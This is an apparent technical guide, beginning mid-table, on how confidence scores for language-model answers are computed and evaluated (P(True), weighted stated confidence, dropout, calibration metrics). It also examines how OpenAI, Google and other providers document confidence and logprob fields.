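| 10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 42 | 48 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 624 | 624 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

P(True) is low for the wrong answer of 48, on which the samples all agreed. But it is even lower for the right answer of 10, and it is high for the wrong answer of 20. The guide sets a threshold for each score on the first 50 problems and tests it on the next 50. Of the answers that passed the P(True) threshold, 52% were right, which is no better than accepting every answer. Of those that passed the threshold for the average probability of the sampled replies, 88.5% were right. The test is small, and GPT-4o could not check its arithmetic in writing, so P(True) may do better in other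 tests. The result still shows that a score can use new evidence and be a poor predictor of whether an answer is right.

### Stated figures weighted by their probabilities

A probability-weighted figure averages all the figures the model might have stated. In the Canberra example, it is $0.40 \times 95 + 0.30 \times 90 + 0.20 \times 99 + 0.10 \times 100 = 94.8$, and it is the same whichever figure the software draws.

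The weighting can recover information that the stated figure loses. The stated figure is a single draw from a distribution, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the answer than the distribution does. Two answers that both get a stated 95% can have different distributions, one leaning towards 99 and the other towards 80.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight distinct values, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. The results appear in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, published in the Findings of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

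Because the scores take so few values, a developer has few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%, so a developer who needed 98% accuracy would have had to discard about another sixth of the labels.

Qwen writes each digit as a separate token, so the researchers weighted the two digits separately:

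$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d)$$

This is an approximation because an API returns the probabilities of the units digit only for the tens digit the model wrote, and those probabilities might be different after an 8 than after a 9. But the tens digit contributes most of the total. The formula would also count the first digit of "100" as ten, though Qwen never stated 100% on this set. Weighting raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and a developer could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels.

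The researchers compared methods by AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. To draw the curve, they reject answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and record the accuracy of those that remain. The area is the average of these accuracies. With three right answers and one wrong one, the accuracies are 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 if the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, so AUARC is 0.94. It falls to 0.48 if the wrong answer has the highest confidence.

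Ties complicate the calculation, because no threshold can separate answers with the same score. Many researchers draw straight lines between the points that thresholds can reach. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when no answers are left, so the last line rises towards a perfect accuracy that no threshold achieves. Agreement among four samples, which has very few possible values, ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

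The table below uses steps and averages results over four sets of texts and products to classify. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Score | AUARC | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.652 | 0.482 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated figure | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Average of four stated figures | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
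| Probability-weighted figure | 0.736 | 0.670 | 1.7 |

Weighting raised the AUARC by 2.3 points over the stated figure with no extra computation. It raised the AUROC by only 0.9 points and left the ECE almost unchanged (0.234 against 0.235), so much of the benefit probably comes from breaking ties. The average of four stated figures did about as well, as expected of a rougher estimate of the same quantity, but took four times as much computation.

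The weighted figure also ranked answers better than the label's token probability did, which suggests that it adds information to that probability. This isn't conclusive, because the token probability came from a separate prompt that didn't ask for a confidence. The researchers also averaged the logprobs of labels longer than one token, which may not be the best way to use them. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the token probability's AUROC dropped to 0.529, barely above chance, while the AUROC of the stated figure stayed at 0.659. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning can make the answer token's probability nearly useless.

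### Scores from inside the model

A model computes its output distribution from its last layer of activations by a fixed calculation. If $A$ stands for the activations at the tokens where the model produced its answer, $P$ for the probabilities and $C$ for a computed score, the data processing inequality applies twice:

$$I(Y;A) \ge I(Y;P) \ge I(Y;C)$$

A model's activations contain all the information in its token probabilities and may contain more, though a probe may not find the extra information. Cacioli's probe ranked answers well, but the test compared it with stated confidence, not with the answer's probabilities.

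Kadavath and colleagues built an early score of this kind, called P(IK), for "I know". They added a small classifier to a language model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how likely the model was to answer correctly. After the classifier was trained on trivia, its score also helped separate the arithmetic, code and story-completion questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on these tasks. The score rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint for a maths problem.

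Such a classifier might learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check this, the researchers trained classifiers for two models of similar ability that had been trained on different data. Each model was only slightly better at predicting its own results than the other's, so general difficulty may account for much of the score.

P(IK) is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes response calibration, which concerns whether one particular answer is right, from capability calibration, which concerns the model's expected accuracy over many answers to the same question. Capability calibration is more useful for deciding how many attempts to allow. If a model is right in 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five is right is $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$. Knowing only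 that one particular attempt failed gives little basis for estimating that chance.

Confidence scores can also be computed from attention. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) compares several such scores with ones based on token probabilities. Neither kind needs an extra run of the model, but a developer who receives only logprobs can't compute a score from attention or activations.

Ma and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, which changes the model's internals instead of reading them. The method keeps the question, reasoning and answer fixed, runs the network several times with random parts switched off, and compares the probability distributions at each answer token. It measures disagreement between the runs as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions.

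Suppose one run gives two possible digits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another run reverses them. The average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693, while each run has an entropy of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, measures the disagreement between the runs, and Ma and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a confidence of 0.63. If both runs gave an even split, the disagreement would be zero and the confidence would be 1, even though neither digit was more likely. The score therefore measures how stable the distribution is across runs, which the original probabilities don't show, but it can miss uncertainty that they do show.

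### Single-pass and multi-pass scores compared

Ma and colleagues call a score single-pass if it reuses the probabilities from the original response, and multi-pass if it needs further runs. The proof covers the single-pass scores in their study, which average token probabilities over either the final answer or the whole response, including the reasoning. P(True) and dropout are multi-pass. The table gives the ECE of four scores for three of the five models.

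| Model and problem set | Accuracy | Whole response (mean) | Answer only (geometric mean) | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.053 | 0.165 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.457 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, GSM8K | 65% | 0.253 | 0.302 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, GSMHard | 32% | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
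| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 70% | 0.266 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

The mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer-only scores in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that build up during the reasoning. In Llama's responses to GSM8K, the average token probability tended to rise towards the end when the final answer was right and to fall when it was wrong.

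The ECE figures are weaker evidence for that explanation than they seem. If a score is too high throughout, adding its ECE to the accuracy gives the average score. For DeepSeek, that average is about 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.91 on GSMHard, although its accuracy halved. For Qwen, it is 0.97 on both. The average score hardly changed on the harder problems, so the score's low ECE on GSM8K is due in large part to the models' high accuracy there.

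Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it had the advantage of using marked answers, which the other scores in the table did not. For each model and problem set, Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate that worked best on 100 marked answers. Raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased Llama's ECE on the 100 GSM8K answers from 0.159 to 0.510. A higher rate generally lowers the confidence, which suits a set where the model is often wrong, so choosing the rate is partly recalibration.

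Dropout also needs about five runs per answer before the score stabilises. The answer-only mean needs no repeated runs, and after recalibration with isotonic regression on graded answers, it had a lower ECE than dropout on GSMHard for four of the five models.

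## How API documentation describes confidence

Most developers learn what a confidence score is from an API's documentation. They need to know what the provider computes the score from and what it is supposed to mean, but the stated meaning doesn't always follow from the computation.

### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI released its Decisions API as a beta on October 6, 2026 and made it generally available on October 22, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper models. The general release announcement, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), describes it as a service for questions with "bounded answers", meaning the developer fixes the possible answers in advance.

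*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) defines three types of answer, which correspond to Jev's. Ganglani's *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial* (2026) uses all three in a sample request about a customer whose package arrived with a shattered screen.

| Type | Question in the sample | Allowed answers | What the API does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Is the customer asking for a refund or return? | Yes or no | Estimates the probability that the condition is true |
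| Choice | What is the main issue? | Shipping damage, billing, setup help, other | Selects one of the options |
| Score | How severe is it? | Low, medium, high, each with a description | Rates the input against the ordered levels |

A predicate answer contains a probability and no separate confidence. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), the sample output for a photo of pelicans has only three fields: the type, the question's name and the probability. It therefore has no second number that could be double-counted. The probability of a mammal is given as 0.0, which is presumably rounded, since an exact zero would mean that a mammal was impossible.

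For choice questions, the API probably returns a probability for every option. *OpenAI makes four* (hev mind, 2026) describes a test of the beta in which the API ranked 30 documents by choosing among them. This would be difficult if the API returned a probability only for the document it chose.

### Advice on thresholds

OpenAI tells developers in *Decisions*, its guide to the API, to set thresholds using "labeled examples from your application". Levin (2026) quotes this passage in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*.

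If the probabilities were calibrated for the developer's own inputs, the costs of mistakes would be enough to set a threshold. Suppose a support team sends billing tickets to one queue and everything else to another. Sending a ticket to billing by mistake costs $a$, and failing to send a real billing ticket there costs $b$. For a ticket with a probability $p$ of being about billing, sending it there costs $(1-p)a$ on average, and not sending it costs $pb$. The team should send the ticket to billing when

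$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold for labelling a ticket as billing is 0.5 if a false label is as bad as a missed billing ticket, and 0.2 if a missed ticket is four times worse. These thresholds are wrong when the probabilities are miscalibrated, so labelled examples are necessary.

Levin tried this on Gemini Decision 1, Google's decision model, using 20 short support tickets, ten of them labelled as billing. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would miss two billing tickets. One was about what happens to extra users when a team reaches its plan's seat limit (0.415), and the other was a request for last year's statements for an audit (0.406). A threshold of 0.35 would catch both, and at least nine of the ten other tickets would still fall below it.

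The wording of the question may explain the two low probabilities better than the model does. The instructions defined billing as "charges, invoices, payments or refunds", and the ticket about seats mentions none of these. Rewriting the definition might therefore help more than moving the threshold. Levin notes that the wording of the criteria affects every probability, and that a stored label is useful only if it is correct and answers the question the model was asked.

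Twenty tickets are too few to choose a real threshold, and Levin recommends at least 100 to 150 labelled examples of each answer. If a threshold catches 80% of all billing tickets, the share it catches in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 100 billing tickets, the standard error falls to 4 points.

In a tutorial, Ganglani suggests acting automatically when a predicate's probability is at least 0.9, described as "high confidence", and passing cases between 0.4 and 0.6 to a more expensive model. Calling this probability "confidence" is risky because a very low probability means the model is confident that the predicate is false.

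A threshold that works for one model can fail for another. In the test by hev mind, decision models reordered the 30 best results of a keyword search. Dropping documents with a probability below 0.1 had worked with Jev. With OpenAI's model, the same rule kept only 6% of the candidates on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and dropped a quarter of the relevant documents.

OpenAI's probabilities may still have been calibrated. If each of 100 searches had one relevant document among its 30 candidates, the rule would drop 2,820 of the 3,000 candidates, including 25 relevant ones. Fewer than 1% of the dropped documents would be relevant, which is consistent with calibrated probabilities below 0.1. The threshold was too high because relevant documents were rare and losing one did a lot of harm.

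In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) warn against the default threshold of 0.5. If a model scored every failure 0.40 and everything else 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default would miss every failure.

Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had marked each log as passing or failing. OpenAI's model was the best at separating the passing logs from the failing ones, although it had ranked documents less well than Jev and two other models in hev mind's test. Its performance on one task was therefore a poor guide to its performance on the other. Husain and Saha recommend choosing a threshold on some of the labelled examples and testing it on the rest, because the examples used to choose a threshold overstate how well it works.

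### A "confidence" equal to the probability

Google makes a stronger claim for its decision model. Its announcement of November 11, 2026, *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026), calls the model's decisions "calibrated". If that is true of support tickets, about 41% of the tickets that the model gives a probability near 0.41 of concerning billing should concern billing.

Levin's two missed tickets were both about billing and had probabilities near 0.41. A calibrated model would produce that result about 17% of the time ($0.415 \times 0.406$), so it is very weak evidence against the claim. But Molas's objection to calling Jev calibrated applies here too, so developers can't assume the claim holds for their own data.

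Levin's example also contains a confidence field. For a ticket from a customer who got a card error when trying to upgrade, the response listed 0.8528589448473877 as both the probability that the ticket was about billing and the confidence.

The two numbers are identical to sixteen decimal places, so here the confidence gives no information beyond the probability. It isn't clear whether the confidence came from Google or from vsql-ai, the extension Levin used to call the model. vsql-ai lets a database send questions to several decision models. The response uses Jev's name for a yes/no question, "noul", so the extension probably converts Google's response into a shared format and may have added the confidence.

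One example also can't show what the field means when the answer is no. It could hold the probability of yes, or the probability of whichever answer is more likely. The two definitions agree for the card ticket, but they differ greatly for others:

| Ticket | Probability of billing | If confidence is the probability of yes | If confidence is the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card error when upgrading | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.853 |
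| Statements for an audit | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.594 |
| Exporting data to a file | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

Suppose a developer sends every answer with a confidence below 0.7 to a person. Under the first definition, the person would have to check the ticket about exporting data, even though the model classified it with near certainty. Under the second, the software would handle that ticket automatically. The developer can find out which definition the API uses by looking at the confidence it returns for one clear "no".

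Neither definition matches the formulas that fit Jev's and Snowflake's confidence scores for choice questions. For the card ticket, one minus the normalised entropy would be 0.40 and the rescaled sum of squares would be 0.50. A developer who switches decision models can't keep the same confidence threshold just because both models return a field called confidence.

### What providers write about logprobs

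OpenAI's recipe *Using logprobs* is dated December 20, 2023, and has since been archived with a warning that it may refer to outdated models. It presents logprobs as a way to "gauge the model's confidence in its output". Logprobs do this if confidence means how likely the model is to produce that output, but not if it means how likely the output is to be right. The recipe makes this distinction later.

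One example in the API documentation classifies headlines as technology, politics, sports or art. For "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", GPT-4o-mini assigned 97.23% probability to "Art" and 1.39% to "Sports". The example requests only two tokens per position, so the output doesn't show which tokens received the remaining 1.38%, which is about as large as the probability of "Sports". It could belong to another wording of the same answer, such as "Arts", or to another category.

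In one recipe, OpenAI suggests classifying headlines automatically when confidence is above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Elsewhere in the recipe, it recommends checking thresholds on the task itself before relying on them, and the headline classifier needs the same check.

Another example shows how easily a low probability can mislead. GPT-4o-mini had to complete a sentence as the user typed it, and the recipe marked a prediction as uncertain if its probability was below 60%. Two predictions fell below that limit:

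| Text so far | Predicted word | Probability | Probability of "My" |
|---|---|---|---|
| My least favorite TV | show | 56.18% | 43.75% |
| My least favorite TV show | is | 49.25% | 49.25% |

OpenAI attributes the low figures to uncertainty about what the user will write next. But nearly all the remaining probability was on "My", the first word of the sentence, so the probability was apparently split between continuing the sentence and repeating it from the start. If we exclude "My" and rescale, "show" has a probability of 99.9% and "is" has 97%, which leaves very little uncertainty about how the sentence continues. Clearer instructions about the format would probably have removed most of the apparent uncertainty.

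Google's documentation goes further and connects low log probabilities with factual errors. *GenerateContentResponse*, Google Cloud's reference for responses from Gemini models, says that a low log probability "can also indicate that the model is 'hallucinating'", or producing false information. *LogprobsResult*, a reference for Java programmers, has the same wording.

With "can", the statement is correct. A low probability is often a sign of error, but it can also come from an unusual phrase or from a question with several good answers. The reference gives no rate, and the rate determines how useful the warning is. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a developer flags every answer that contains a very improbable token:

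| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4 | 6 |
| Right answers | 18 | 72 |
| Share wrong | 18% | 8% |

In this invented case, a flagged answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but most flagged answers are right and most wrong answers are not flagged. Google's wording would also be true of a signal that caught nearly every error. A reader could easily, and wrongly, assume that a high log probability indicates a true statement. Common misconceptions can have high log probabilities, and chat models can be overconfident.

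Google Cloud also documents an average logprob, `avgLogprobs`, for comparing the quality of responses of different lengths. A higher average "suggests a more confident and coherent response". But if a long summary includes an invoice total, one improbable digit in that total would barely lower the average, so a coherent summary with the wrong total could still have a high average.

Dong says more modestly in Google's guide to logprobs that a logprob closer to 0 means higher confidence in the model's "choice". The choice is a token, so this only restates the definition of a logprob.

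### Where logprobs are still available

Some of the newest models don't return logprobs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's changelog.

Google seems to have made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports getting no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash through either of Google's APIs. The feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in Dong's guide. According to a reply, this is intended, and Google no longer returns logprobs for any 3.X model. If so, much of Google's advice on logprobs applies only to its older models.

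The lack of token probabilities may matter less for GPT-6 Astra than it seems to. OpenAI doesn't let developers turn off the model's reasoning, and Welch and colleagues found that after reasoning, the token probability of the final answer can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities from the reasoning itself might still have helped, as they did in tests by Ma and colleagues.

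Developers who can't see logprobs would still learn something from a confidence score that the provider computed from them. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, or send the same question several times and compare the answers. Developers can't change GPT-6 Astra's temperature, so how much its answers vary depends on OpenAI's setting.

A developer could also send the Decisions API a question with GPT-6 Astra's answer and use a predicate to ask whether the answer is correct. This resembles P(True), except that a different model, GPT-6 Luna, judges the answer. GPT-6 Luna might detect a mistake that GPT-6 Astra makes every time, but it might also reject a correct answer that it can't verify. The resulting probability would be GPT-6 Luna's, so it would show GPT-6 Astra's uncertainty only indirectly.

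### One word for several quantities

Google's reference for Gemini responses uses "confidence" or "confident" for at least three things besides the average logprob's "confident and coherent response". Google Cloud describes them as follows:

| Field | What the confidence concerns |
|---|---|
| `logProbability` | The token the model chose |
| `confidenceScores` | Whether a source supports a claim in the response |
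| `googleSearchDynamicRetrievalScore` | Whether a web search would help answer the prompt |

None of these is the probability that the answer is right. A source can fully support a claim and still be wrong, so a support score of 0.95 doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of support scores is empty, and Google Cloud tells developers to ignore it. Software that rejects low-scoring claims and treats a missing score as zero would reject every claim after an upgrade to these models.

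Some definitions of confidence are circular. In a reference page last updated on April 25, 2026, Google Cloud defines a score for annotations as a "confidence estimate between 0.0 and 1.0", where a higher value means "greater confidence that the annotation is positive". Developers can tell from this which way the scale runs, but not whether 80% of annotations with a score of 0.8 are positive.

When a user creates an annotation, the same field contains 0 for negative or 1 for positive instead of a model's estimate. Reviewing an existing annotation doesn't change its score. A developer who measured calibration on all the annotations together would count users' entries as perfect predictions by the model. If users created half of the annotations and the model's scores for the rest had an expected calibration error of 0.20, the combined error could be as low as 0.10.

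In document processing, Box computes its confidence score by comparing several model responses, while Extend's older score uses token probabilities. A 0.90 from one therefore doesn't mean the same as a 0.90 from the other, even for the same invoice total.

Box suggests minimal review for scores of 0.90 and above, light review from 0.70 to 0.89, and manual review below 0.70. It describes these thresholds as starting points and recommends checking them against the customer's own documents. This matters because a smudge could make a 3 look like an 8 in every response, so the wrong value could get a high score and little or no review.

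GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, defines its class probabilities in a way that customers can test. Its *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?*, last updated on September 11, 2025, states that a class probability of 90% means that "90% of the time on similar documents our detector is correct".

A customer could check this by collecting 200 documents of known origin that the detector rated at about 90%. If the statement holds for these documents, the detector should be right on about 180 of them, and random variation would usually leave the number between 172 and 188. A result of 150 would show that the stated meaning doesn't apply to that customer's documents. The statement is weak because it relies on the phrase "similar documents", and essays by schoolchildren may differ a great deal from the texts that GPTZero used to set its probabilities.

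GPTZero also returns a confidence category of high, medium or low. If the company derives this category from the class probabilities, the category adds no information to them, but it may save customers from having to choose a threshold.

### What a complete description would include

The table compares the scores that these providers document. The last column assumes that the reader has the probabilities for the answer.

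| Score | What it is computed from | Stated meaning or use | Can it add to the answer's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions, predicate | GPT-6 Luna's judgement of a yes/no question | Probability that the condition is true | No, it is the probability |
| Gemini Decision 1 confidence, as returned by vsql-ai | Apparently the probability | Unclear for "no" answers | No, if it always matches the probability |
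| Jev confidence | Apparently the listed probabilities | Helps decide whether to act | No, if this is right |
| Snowflake confidence | Normalised entropy of the listed probabilities | Not interchangeable with a probability | No |
| Gemini `avgLogprobs` | Logprobs of the response's tokens | A more confident and coherent response | No |
| Extend's older score | Token probabilities | Confidence in an extracted value | No |
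| Box confidence | Several model responses | How much review a value needs | Yes |
| GPTZero class probability | The detector's classification | Share of similar documents it classifies correctly | No, it is the probability |
| Google Cloud annotation score | An estimate or a user's entry | Confidence that the annotation is positive | Depends on how Google computes the estimate |

For developers to use a confidence score without guesswork, its documentation should answer these questions:

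- **What goes into the score?** A developer who knows this can tell whether the score could add to the probabilities or only summarises them.
- **What is the formula?** With the formula, developers can reproduce the score, correct the probabilities and recompute it, and see whether it changes with the number of options.
- **What does it refer to?** A yes/no question needs a statement of whether the number concerns "yes" or the answer the model chose. A score for free text needs to specify whether it covers one token, one field or the whole response.
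- **How often are answers with this score right?** A useful figure would come with the test data, so that customers can judge how closely their own inputs resemble it.
- **When can it change or disappear?** A model update can make a threshold obsolete, and software needs to treat an empty value differently from a low one.

Snowflake's documentation could cover much of this for its score in two sentences: "Confidence is one minus the normalised entropy of the probabilities in this response. It isn't the chance that the answer is right, and adding unlikely options can raise it."
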